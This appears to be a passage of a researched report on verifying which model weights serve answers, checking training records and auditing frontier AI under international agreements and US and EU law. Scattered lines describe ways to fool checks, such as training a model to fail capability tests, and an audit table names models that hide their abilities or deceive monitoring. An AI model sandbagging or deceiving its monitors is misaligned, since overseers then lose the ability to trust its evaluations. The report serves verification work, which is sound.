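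### Reflection 70B: scores that nobody could reproduce

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model" and claimed it beat GPT-4o on every benchmark tested. Outside testers could not reproduce the results, and Shumer apologized five days later (Davison, *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*). One evaluator tested the model through a private API and then tested the published weights. In a statement quoted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the evaluator reported "significantly worse results" from the weights and asked why the published version was not the one behind the API.

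Shumer later conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", according to The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024). This was the main failure, and a certificate for the training would not have fixed it. Outsiders also couldn't tell which weights had produced the private API's answers.

About a month later, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had provided training data, released a report saying he had reproduced all but two of the scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company had helped to host the model, replied that at least four had changed. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* describes a Reddit user's objection that Chaudhary could have spent the month fine-tuning a new model to support his account. If Shumer had committed to the weights by publishing a hash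 of them on 5 September, Chaudhary could have shown that he was testing the original model.

### Anthropic: faults in the serving system

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains each of them:

- From 5 August, the system sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how it shared out the traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same servers, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.
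- From 25 August, an error on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. A few answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.
- A change deployed around the same time exposed a fault in the software that picks the next token, which could drop the most probable one.

As an example of the last fault, suppose a model gives "4" a 97% chance of following "2 + 2 =". If the software drops that token, it has to choose from the tokens that share the remaining 3%, and the answer will be wrong even though the weights favoured the right one.

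Nothing in Anthropic's account gives reason to doubt how it trained the models or their earlier test results. The faults arose in serving the models, and comparing hashes of the weights would probably not have caught them. The second and third faults affected how the servers used the weights, not the weights themselves, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the servers for longer inputs had different weights. Anthropic didn't detect the problems in its own evaluations, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

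Anthropic also says that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand or server load. Customers cannot directly check that statement or the percentages in the account.

### Signed files and build records

A digital signature provides most of the link between a downloaded model and the certified one. The developer signs the weights with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed them and whether they have changed since. Large models come in many files, so the developer can hash each file and sign the list of hashes. Customers who run the model themselves can compare those hashes with the ones in the training certificate.

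Software developers can also sign a record, called build provenance, of how they produced a file. SLSA ("Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts") is a standard for these records. Its levels set increasingly strict requirements for showing that nobody has tampered with a program and that it comes from the stated source code. For a model, a similar record could name the training program, the data and the computers. This would be weaker than a conformance certificate, because a verifier would have to trust the system that ran the job, without anyone replaying training steps or checking a proof.

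SLSA's list of things it does not cover includes code quality and whether the producer deserves trust. Provenance does not show whether the programmers followed secure coding practices, so a program full of security holes can have a perfect build record, just as the wrong-label model from the first section can have a perfect training record.

### Attestation and proofs of inference

Customers who use an API can't hash the weights, so they need evidence from the provider's computers. Secure hardware, which could also run an auditor's loss test, can provide it. When the protected serving software starts, the processor hashes it and signs the result, which is called attestation. The software can then hash the weights as it loads them. The customer compares both hashes with published ones and sends encrypted questions that only the attested software can read.

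The slowdown looks manageable. Cai and colleagues served a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one H100, with and without this protection. Protection reduced output by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, when the H100 handled 64 requests at a time, and by 15% when it handled one. Providers would still have to adopt the hardware, publish the hashes and let outsiders inspect the serving software.

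Attestation would have exposed a customized Llama 4 if LMArena had required the hash of the public version. It would not have exposed a fault like the one in Anthropic's token selection, because the processor would have correctly attested the faulty program.

A proof of inference could catch that kind of fault. The provider proves that an answer follows from the committed weights, the input and the declared rule for picking tokens. If the rule and the random numbers are fixed, each token has only one correct value. A program that drops the most probable token will sometimes produce a different value, which the provider can't prove correct.

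The main obstacle is time. Proving a 500-token answer would take more than three minutes at the speed Xia and colleagues cited, and about ten seconds at Attestable's.

Customers wouldn't need a proof of every answer. The provider could sign each answer when sending it, and customers could later demand proofs for a random selection. If another model had written 10% of the answers, 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

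The customer would still need a training proof for the same weights. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) said they knew of no system that connected all the steps from the data to the final answer.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a check that needs less compute, in which a trusted copy of the model predicts each token using the provider's random seed. Suppose the model gives "yes" a 60% chance, and the program picks "yes" whenever the random number is below 0.6. If the number is 0.3, both copies should pick "yes". Rounding differences between chips rarely change the choice, but a compressed model's choices will differ from the trusted copy's more often. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished 4-bit compression from honest serving almost perfectly. It requires the provider to use an agreed seed and someone trustworthy to have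 the weights.

### Testing a service from the outside

Without the provider's help, an auditor can only compare the text from the API with text from a known copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical question about whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. One way to measure similarity is to count the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose that two answers from the API match at 12 positions on average, two from the known copy also match at 12, and one from each match at only 10. The difference between the sets is

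12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4

If both sets came from the same model, the result should be close to zero. The auditor shuffles the answers between the sets many times to see how often chance alone gives a difference as large as 4.

This works poorly when a provider replaces only some of the answers. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy. A provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

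Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. They add up how surprising each token is to that model and calculate

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If the expected total is 40 and the standard deviation is 5, an answer with a total of 42 scores 0.4 and one with 60 scores 4. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all their answers more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are too many.

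They tested the method on 26 apparently honest services for two open models. With 200 requests per audit, it wrongly flagged each service in at most 6.9% of audits. To simulate cheating, they mixed in real answers from other models. The table shows how often the method detected this when 10% of the answers came from another model.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
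| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

The method is therefore good at detecting unrelated models but can miss an older version completely. It also almost never flagged the Qwen services that openly used 4-bit compression. But it flagged a service that adds its own system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message) in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. A flag shows that the answers are unusual for the claimed model, but not why. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use the method on private models.

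*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the official services for private models with three unofficial resellers. The study used a fingerprinting program that sends chosen questions and matches the answers to known models. For 11 of the 24 services tested, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. In a controlled trial, the program wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, fewer than one false match would be expected among 24 services.

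A matching fingerprint did not guarantee quality. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the fingerprint of the right model, but they scored about 37% on a medical exam, while the official service scored 83.8%. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Benchmark scores can also be misleading about a model's identity. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini matched the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Qwen2.5-7B scored within two points of the real GPT-4o-mini on difficult science questions but far below it on competition mathematics.

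### Prompts, tools and filters

Even if a customer knew that every answer came from the certified weights, the company could still change the product built around those weights. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product and reports that the API was unaffected.

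On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the assistant's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. On 26 March, it introduced a fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of testing had found no problem with that line, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. A proof of inference could have been valid for answers affected by any of these changes, because the model was correctly processing the instructions and text it received.

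Tools can change what a model can do by much more than a few percent. A certified score for answering questions from memory doesn't show how well the same model does with a search engine. A model that can run programs can test an exploit and correct it, which a model that only writes text can't do. A filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model reduces what users can get from it. Two companies could serve the same certified weights, one with a filter and one without, and a user might get a working exploit only from the unfiltered service.

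A provider could include the system prompt, the list of tools and the filter in its attestation, so that an auditor could test the whole product and customers could check that they were using the same one. Each later change would give the product a new hash, and the auditor would have to decide which tests to repeat. An auditor of Claude Code would have had to do this at least three times in about six weeks. A hash also can't guarantee that a search engine will return the same results later as it did during the audit.

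## Verification plans for international agreements on AI

A training certificate covers a model that its developer has declared, so an undeclared training run has no certificate to check. If states agreed to limit AI development, each would also need evidence that the others weren't training models in secret. Plans for verifying such agreements therefore combine replay and proofs of training with ways of tracking and monitoring AI chips. Most of this work concerns what the chips ran, and only a small part concerns what the resulting models can do.

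### Catching a large run by inspecting chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme with three parts:

1. At random times, software built into each chip saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory and records their hash.
2. The developer keeps a training trace for every large run and uses it to explain where the saved weights came from.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know how many each owner has.

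A chip usually holds only part of a large model, but even that part contains millions of numbers that a different run would almost certainly not reproduce. If an inspector finds a hash that matches none of the declared runs, the owner has to explain where it came from. If the owner produces a training trace, the inspector can replay parts of it, much as in Proof-of-Learning.

One chip from each illegal run is enough. Suppose a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the limit for a run is 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Shavit calculates the chance of catching a run that reaches twice the limit, because weights saved in the first half are not evidence of a violation. At full speed, about 315 chips could complete the second half in a year, which is 0.315% of the company's stock. If each chip saves its weights every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of saving at least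 one copy in a month. A random inspection therefore finds evidence about 0.3% of the time, and a 90% chance of catching the run takes

ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.003) ≈ 770 inspections a year

Shavit also estimated that monitoring the whole world would take 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The estimate assumes there are ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. There are now 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to a count cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That would raise the number of inspectors to about 470 if Shavit's other assumptions still held.

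The scheme has a large gap, because scientists also use these chips for work such as climate modelling, and the chip's software can't reliably distinguish that work from training. Shavit says that until it can, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only chips whose owners let inspectors monitor them.

### What was run and what the model can do

Baker, Kulp and colleagues developed a broader plan in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in July 2025. In their terms, a prover (a company or government) tries to show a verifier (another government or an international body) that it is complying with an agreement. The prover declares its large groups of chips and what it used them for. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips, or the amount of work they could do over several months. The verifier then has four subgoals:

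| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared work took place and gave the declared results | What was run |
| 1.B | The declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires | Capability, data or code, depending on the rule |
| 2.A | Declared chips did no large amount of undeclared work | What was run |
| 2.B | The prover has no large undeclared group of chips | What could have been run |

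A conformance certificate helps with subgoal 1.A. Capability testing belongs to 1.B, so a verifier could complete the other three subgoals without querying any model. Even 1.B doesn't always involve capability, since a verifier checking a rule about data only has to examine the data.

Baker and colleagues argue that a verification plan is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. If the verifier would catch 99% of false training records but only 60% of hidden data centres, a government planning to cheat will build a hidden data centre, and better proofs of training would not raise its chance of being caught.

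They propose six separate layers of evidence:

- security features in the AI chips, which could sign a record of the work the chips do
- network taps, which log samples of the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

Each layer should be able to cover all four subgoals, so that an agreement can survive if one layer fails. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but many of the necessary devices do not exist yet. They expect that a determined state could get around the first three layers until much more research is done.

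Some of the obstacles to verification are practical. A tap on the traffic between servers might carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only a sample of that traffic. The security features in existing chips may have faults that software updates can't fix. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Verification layers that rely on people could start much sooner. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would risk many leaks. This protection may weaken as AI does more of the engineering. People can also report what a training record leaves out, such as a developer hiding the results of a dangerous-capability test.

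### Replaying declared work

For subgoal 1.A, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier replay random parts of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust. The verifier supplies and guards the chips. The prover controls what information leaves the building, and might release only "pass" or "fail".

Replay alone isn't enough if the prover can write misleading code. For example, the prover could hide finished weights in the "training data" and submit a program that copies them into the model instead of computing gradients. Every replay would match, so the verifier would also have to inspect the program to check that it trains the model.

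A prover could also claim to have done more work than it did. Suppose a cluster can do 100 units of work in a month, and its owner declares 100 units of small training jobs. If 30 of those units are copies of jobs that ran only once, the owner has 30 units of computing time for a secret project. Replaying the copied jobs would still give the declared results. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicates. A prover could instead add unnecessary calculations to its declared code and never run them, which is harder to detect.

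One of the checks that Baker and colleagues propose uses the model's performance. The verifier tests whether successive checkpoints improve roughly as scaling laws predict, since invented checkpoints might not. The verifier is looking for signs of forgery, and the check sets no standard for how well the finished model must perform. If training diverged in an honestly reported run, the checkpoints would also depart from the predicted trend, so the verifier could mistake a training failure for fraud. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such trends are imprecise and may apply only to some kinds of training.

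### Which rules need tests

The choice of rule determines whether verification has to involve capability at all.

| Possible rule | What the verifier needs to know about declared work | Tests of the model |
|---|---|---|
| No model trained with more than *X* operations | Amount of computation in every run, including the runs that produced any starting weights | None |
| No training on a named dataset | Data used in every run | None |
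| No training for a fixed period | Chips were off or doing permitted work | None |
| No model that scores above *Y* on agreed tests | Final weights of every run | Every model that might exceed *Y* |
| No wide release before a model passes risk tests | Weights behind every large service | Every model before release |
| Other countries get access to a developer's best model | Which weights answer their requests | Comparison with the developer's other models |

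All of these rules also require evidence that no large workload went undeclared. Without it, a country could prove that one run stayed below a compute cap and then train a larger model elsewhere.

Conformance evidence suits the first three rules best, but a ban on data is harder to verify than it looks, because a developer could train a model on permitted data and then fine-tune it briefly on a small banned dataset. Baker and colleagues say their methods could show that 90% of a frontier model's training data complied with a rule, but not necessarily 100%, because a violation could take very little computation.

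A pause in training with fixed dates needs no tests, but if the pause lasts only while a model's risks remain unmanageable, someone has to measure those risks to decide when training may resume.

Checking a capability ceiling requires testing the committed weights on terms that both sides have agreed. Shavit allows for tests that include fine-tuning the model on a task, which might reveal an ability that ordinary questions would miss. His list of possible rules also includes one that would require a model to stay below an agreed benchmark score if its developer used more than a set amount of computation on reinforcement learning to train it to write code.

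### Counting the operations in a training run

For a dense language model, a common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations, which makes six in all. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

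6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

An auditor can read both inputs to the formula from a verified training record, and the zero-knowledge plan for frontier models could prove the total computation without revealing the model's design. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should include only the weights used for each token. For reinforcement learning, it should also include the computation used to generate answers.

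The verifier also has to count every stage of training toward the cap. Otherwise, a developer could stop just below the cap, call the result a new starting model and train it for as long again.

### Finding undeclared runs

Several groups worked on the problem of undeclared computation in 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses subgoals 1.A and 2.A by recording the data that enter and leave a cluster. It does not cover hidden clusters, and someone still has to check the records against the declared work.

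Power measurements might reveal undeclared work on known chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warned in April that power alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling. It found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms.

In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reported experiments that compared the electric current a chip drew with recordings of declared work. The comparison worked when the recordings covered every declared job, but honest work missing from them set off alarms. When the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. Hidden training, honest training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so the score didn't distinguish them.

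This kind of alarm would suit an agreement under which owners must declare everything their chips do. It would be much less useful under an agreement that bans only training, because most alarms might come from permitted work. The researchers also made the reference recordings from their own honest runs, whereas a verifier might have to rely on recordings from a government it doesn't trust.

Hidden data centres are probably the hardest problem in verifying an international agreement on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for such agreements. Four include cryptographic proofs of training and three include rerunning declared work, but finding undeclared chips gets less attention.

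Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had located facilities housing only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a full search could find more. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

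Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Running at a realistic 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s could do the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in about 110 days. A country might therefore be able to train a model of that size at a site that satellites could miss.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computation needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before the monitoring of known ones does. Tracking new chips from the factory would help, since only a few companies make the essential parts, but it wouldn't locate chips hidden before the agreement began.

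### A fixed cap and improving methods

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Ho and co-authors, whose work Baker and colleagues cite, estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months since 2012. Their range was wide, from 5 to 14 months.

Suppose an agreement sets a cap of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and these trends continue. The table shows how much computation the original methods would have needed to match a later run at the cap.

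| Time since the agreement | If needs halve every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 times the cap | 2.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 2 years | 3.3 times | 8 times | 28 times |
| 4 years | 11 times | 64 times | 776 times |

The cap therefore allows better models each year, and predictions of how much better they will be become less certain. After four years, the highest figure in the table is about 70 times the lowest. These figures concern only loss and do not measure capability.

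The rate may also have changed since 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation.

Negotiators could lower the cap to compensate. At the middle rate, it would have to fall to about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations after two years. About 1,250 H100s could perform that many in 110 days at 40% of full speed, in a facility far too small for satellites to find reliably. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't stop a given capability from eventually spreading. They think it could keep the most advanced models under oversight long enough for others to prepare defences.

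### Rules about training or rules about capability

Shavit argues for rules about training because large runs need thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, which makes them much easier to observe than a model's abilities. He also says total compute has proved to be an indicator of capability. Baker and colleagues add that chips are easier to account for than electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no space.

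Such rules also leave less room for dispute. If two governments disagree about an operation count or a replayed step, both can repeat the calculation. Testing whether a model can help design a weapon gives them more to disagree about, including which questions to ask, what tools to allow and whether the testers tried hard enough. A developer could also defeat a capability limit by training a model to fail the test, but this wouldn't reduce the number of operations in the training record.

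The argument against these rules is that compute and data are poor measures of danger. Baker and colleagues warn that a limit on operations may not prevent harmful capabilities. Shavit concedes that scaling laws can't reliably predict a model's abilities. A cap could block a large weather-forecasting model but allow a smaller model that writes exploits.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers may create AIs "above a specified capability level". A verifier can't apply that definition using only a training record, even a complete one.

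The arguments for observability are convincing reasons to use compute to decide which runs to inspect, but much weaker reasons to skip testing. An agreement could require a full training record and capability tests for every model above a compute threshold, then lower the threshold as methods improve. Dangerous models below the threshold would remain a problem, and negotiators would still have to agree on the tests.

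### Proposals for slowing AI in 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that a collective slowdown would require a way for companies and countries to verify that everyone else was complying.

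In November, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed one such tool in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log all its computing time, sort it into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. In their example, the share of computing time used to make AI more capable falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers.

Dean and Larsen judge the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. The auditor would have to decide which projects make AI more capable, which they admit is hard to define precisely. A company could also make faster progress with the remaining 20% if its methods improved. The disclosures would verify a cut in research spending, but someone would still have to test new models to find out whether progress had slowed.

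Amodei puts more weight on human evaluators. In September he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He described this as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing.

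Evaluators inside a company could compare its training records with its test results and ask staff about any discrepancy. A rival government would have to trust the evaluators or send its own people into laboratories that hold some of the other country's most valuable secrets.

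## What certificates can show under current AI laws and audits

The EU AI Act and the new AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require statements from developers, such as an estimate of the training computation, a description of the data or a published plan for managing risks, but they do not require proof of how a developer trained a model. EU regulators can also demand access to a model and test it, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. A conformance certificate could support some of a developer's statements, but it would rarely be enough to show compliance.

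For now, these certificates also cover models trained with far less compute than the ones the laws target. Training Open-1B took about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations, assuming six operations per weight per token. The EU's threshold for its strictest rules is about 2,600 times that, and the threshold in New York and Illinois is about 26,000 times that.

### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The current rule, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

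A model below the threshold can still belong to the class if tests show it is capable enough or the Commission designates it. A certificate proving a total of 9 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore remove the presumption but would not settle how the Commission should classify the model.

The legal total also differs from the number of operations in a training trace. In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) explained what to count:

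| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Testing the finished model |
| Training of any existing weights that the developer built on | Failed experiments |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer threw away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |

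If a developer generates 100 texts and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts toward the legal total. A training trace begins with the finished dataset, so it would leave out the computation used to generate the texts. A log of everything the developer's chips did would include tests and failed experiments, which don't count. To prove the total, a developer would need records of both training and data generation, sorted by what counts under the Commission's rules.

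The law requires much less than that. Developers make their own estimate, from chip use or the model's design, and it only has to be accurate to within 30% in their best judgement. A developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith when the true figure was 10.4 × 10²⁴, which is over the threshold. A certified count would be an improvement for models this close to the threshold.

### Documentation and the training-data summary

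Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. *Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, which include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the data came from and how the developer filtered it, the number of computing operations, and the energy used. For models with systemic risk, the developer must add its test methods and results.

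A certificate would be good evidence of the training steps and the operations in them. It could show that the developer trained on the committed data, but not that the stated origin of the data was true or that the filters worked. It would not be evidence of the reasons for a design choice or of the test results.

The law may eventually require better evidence about computation. *Article 53*, as published on the European Commission's website, lets the Commission set methods for measuring computation and energy use, to allow for "comparable and verifiable documentation". The Commission could use this power to describe an acceptable compute record, though that would be much less demanding than requiring proof of every training step.

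The public has access to much less. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For text collected from the web, a large company lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took, so a company that used a million domains could leave out 900,000 of them. The template doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources, and developers give the amount of data only as one of three very broad ranges.

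The AI Office may check that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used a specific work. A novelist whose website is among the 900,000 therefore can't learn from the summary whether her book was in the training data. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer such questions about unlisted domains. A certificate that compared her text with the committed data could give her a much better answer, at least for exact copies.

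A company that modifies someone else's model, and so becomes its legal provider, only has to summarize the data it added and name the original model. A reader would need the original developer's summary to find out what the model was trained on earlier.

### Evaluations and the Code of Practice

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the duties that depend most on a model's behaviour. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A conformance certificate is irrelevant to nearly all of these duties. It could identify the weights that a developer tested, but a published hash would do that without proof of training.

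The AI Office can also test a model itself if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 92*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission demand access to the model, including its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. This can extend to all the access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging, so that the developer can't see the test questions or train its next model on them.

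An examiner with this much access could probably replay some training steps if the developer had kept the checkpoints and batches and used repeatable arithmetic. But the regulation concerns access for testing the model and does not require developers to keep a training trace. A developer that had deleted its intermediate checkpoints could still give the examiners everything on the list.

Most developers can show compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments on documentation, copyright and safety. The European Commission says it will focus on whether companies that follow the Code keep those commitments. Other companies must show compliance in another adequate way, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. A company could include training certificates in its evidence of compliance, though they would mainly help with documentation.

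These duties have applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Their developers don't have to retrain them, and they may leave gaps in the data summary if the information no longer exists, as long as they say so and explain why. It is probably too late to produce a training certificate for many of these models.

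### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report, and to report critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A certificate would add little, because these duties concern how a company handles risks. An older California law, mentioned in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, requires developers to post documentation online about the data used to train a generative AI system. A certificate would be more relevant to that law, although it again requires only a statement from the developer.

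New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (IRMI) and requires large developers to publish safety protocols. The largest Llama 3.1 model, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is over the EU's threshold but under New York's. A new state office will have the power to make rules under the Act, so the details may change (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

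Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits. Its SB 315 covers models above the same 10²⁶ threshold, but its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to third-party verification. Some disclosure and whistleblower rules begin in January 2027. The duties to have a safety framework and an annual audit begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

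The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for its framework (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The framework must cover matters such as risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of models that only the company's own staff use (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). It must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights and makes sure that its staff follow the framework (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor can check most of this with documents, interviews and security tests.

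An auditor would have much more reason to ask for a training certificate if the developer's framework included a promise about training. For example, if the developer promised to remove instructions for making nerve agents from its training data, the auditor could use a certificate to check whether the data had included any document on a list of such instructions.

None of the three major proposals in the US Congress for regulating frontier AI had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

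The table rates each duty by what a conformance certificate would contribute.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Value of a conformance certificate |
|---|---|---|
| EU: notify the AI Office above 10²⁵ operations | In force | Partial evidence: proves the operations in recorded runs, but not those used to generate data |
| EU: technical documentation | In force | Partial evidence: strong for training steps, none for design reasons or test results |
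| EU: public summary of training data | In force | Partial evidence: ties the summary to the committed data, but does not prove where the data came from |
| EU: evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports | In force | Beside the point |
| California: documentation about training data | In force | Partial evidence, as for the EU summary |
| California SB 53: risk framework and reports | In force | Beside the point |
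| New York RAISE Act: safety protocols above 10²⁶ operations | Starts January 2027 | Partial evidence for the threshold, beside the point for the protocols |
| Illinois SB 315: risk framework and annual audit | Starts January 2028 | Beside the point, unless the framework includes promises about training |

A certificate would not prove full compliance with any of these duties. It would come closest with the operation count in the EU's technical documentation, which a developer could prove if its records covered every stage that counts toward the total.

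### What auditors propose

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing AI companies. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. The auditor mostly takes the company's word for what it did at the first level, and assumes at the fourth that the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Evidence about training | Tests and monitoring | What the audit can still miss |
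|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | The company's written statements | The auditor's own tests through an API, with safety filters on or off | Abilities that need skilled prompting, undisclosed training runs, any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Samples of training logs and data, records of computing use | Repeats of some company tests, plus checks for models that hide their abilities | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
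| 3. High | All training data, detailed logs and compute records with cryptographic backing, such as a "proof of training" | Continuous monitoring and study of the models' internal workings | Deception that compromises the monitoring, tampered hardware |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs across the company's computers | Checks of the hardware itself, several independent audit teams and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

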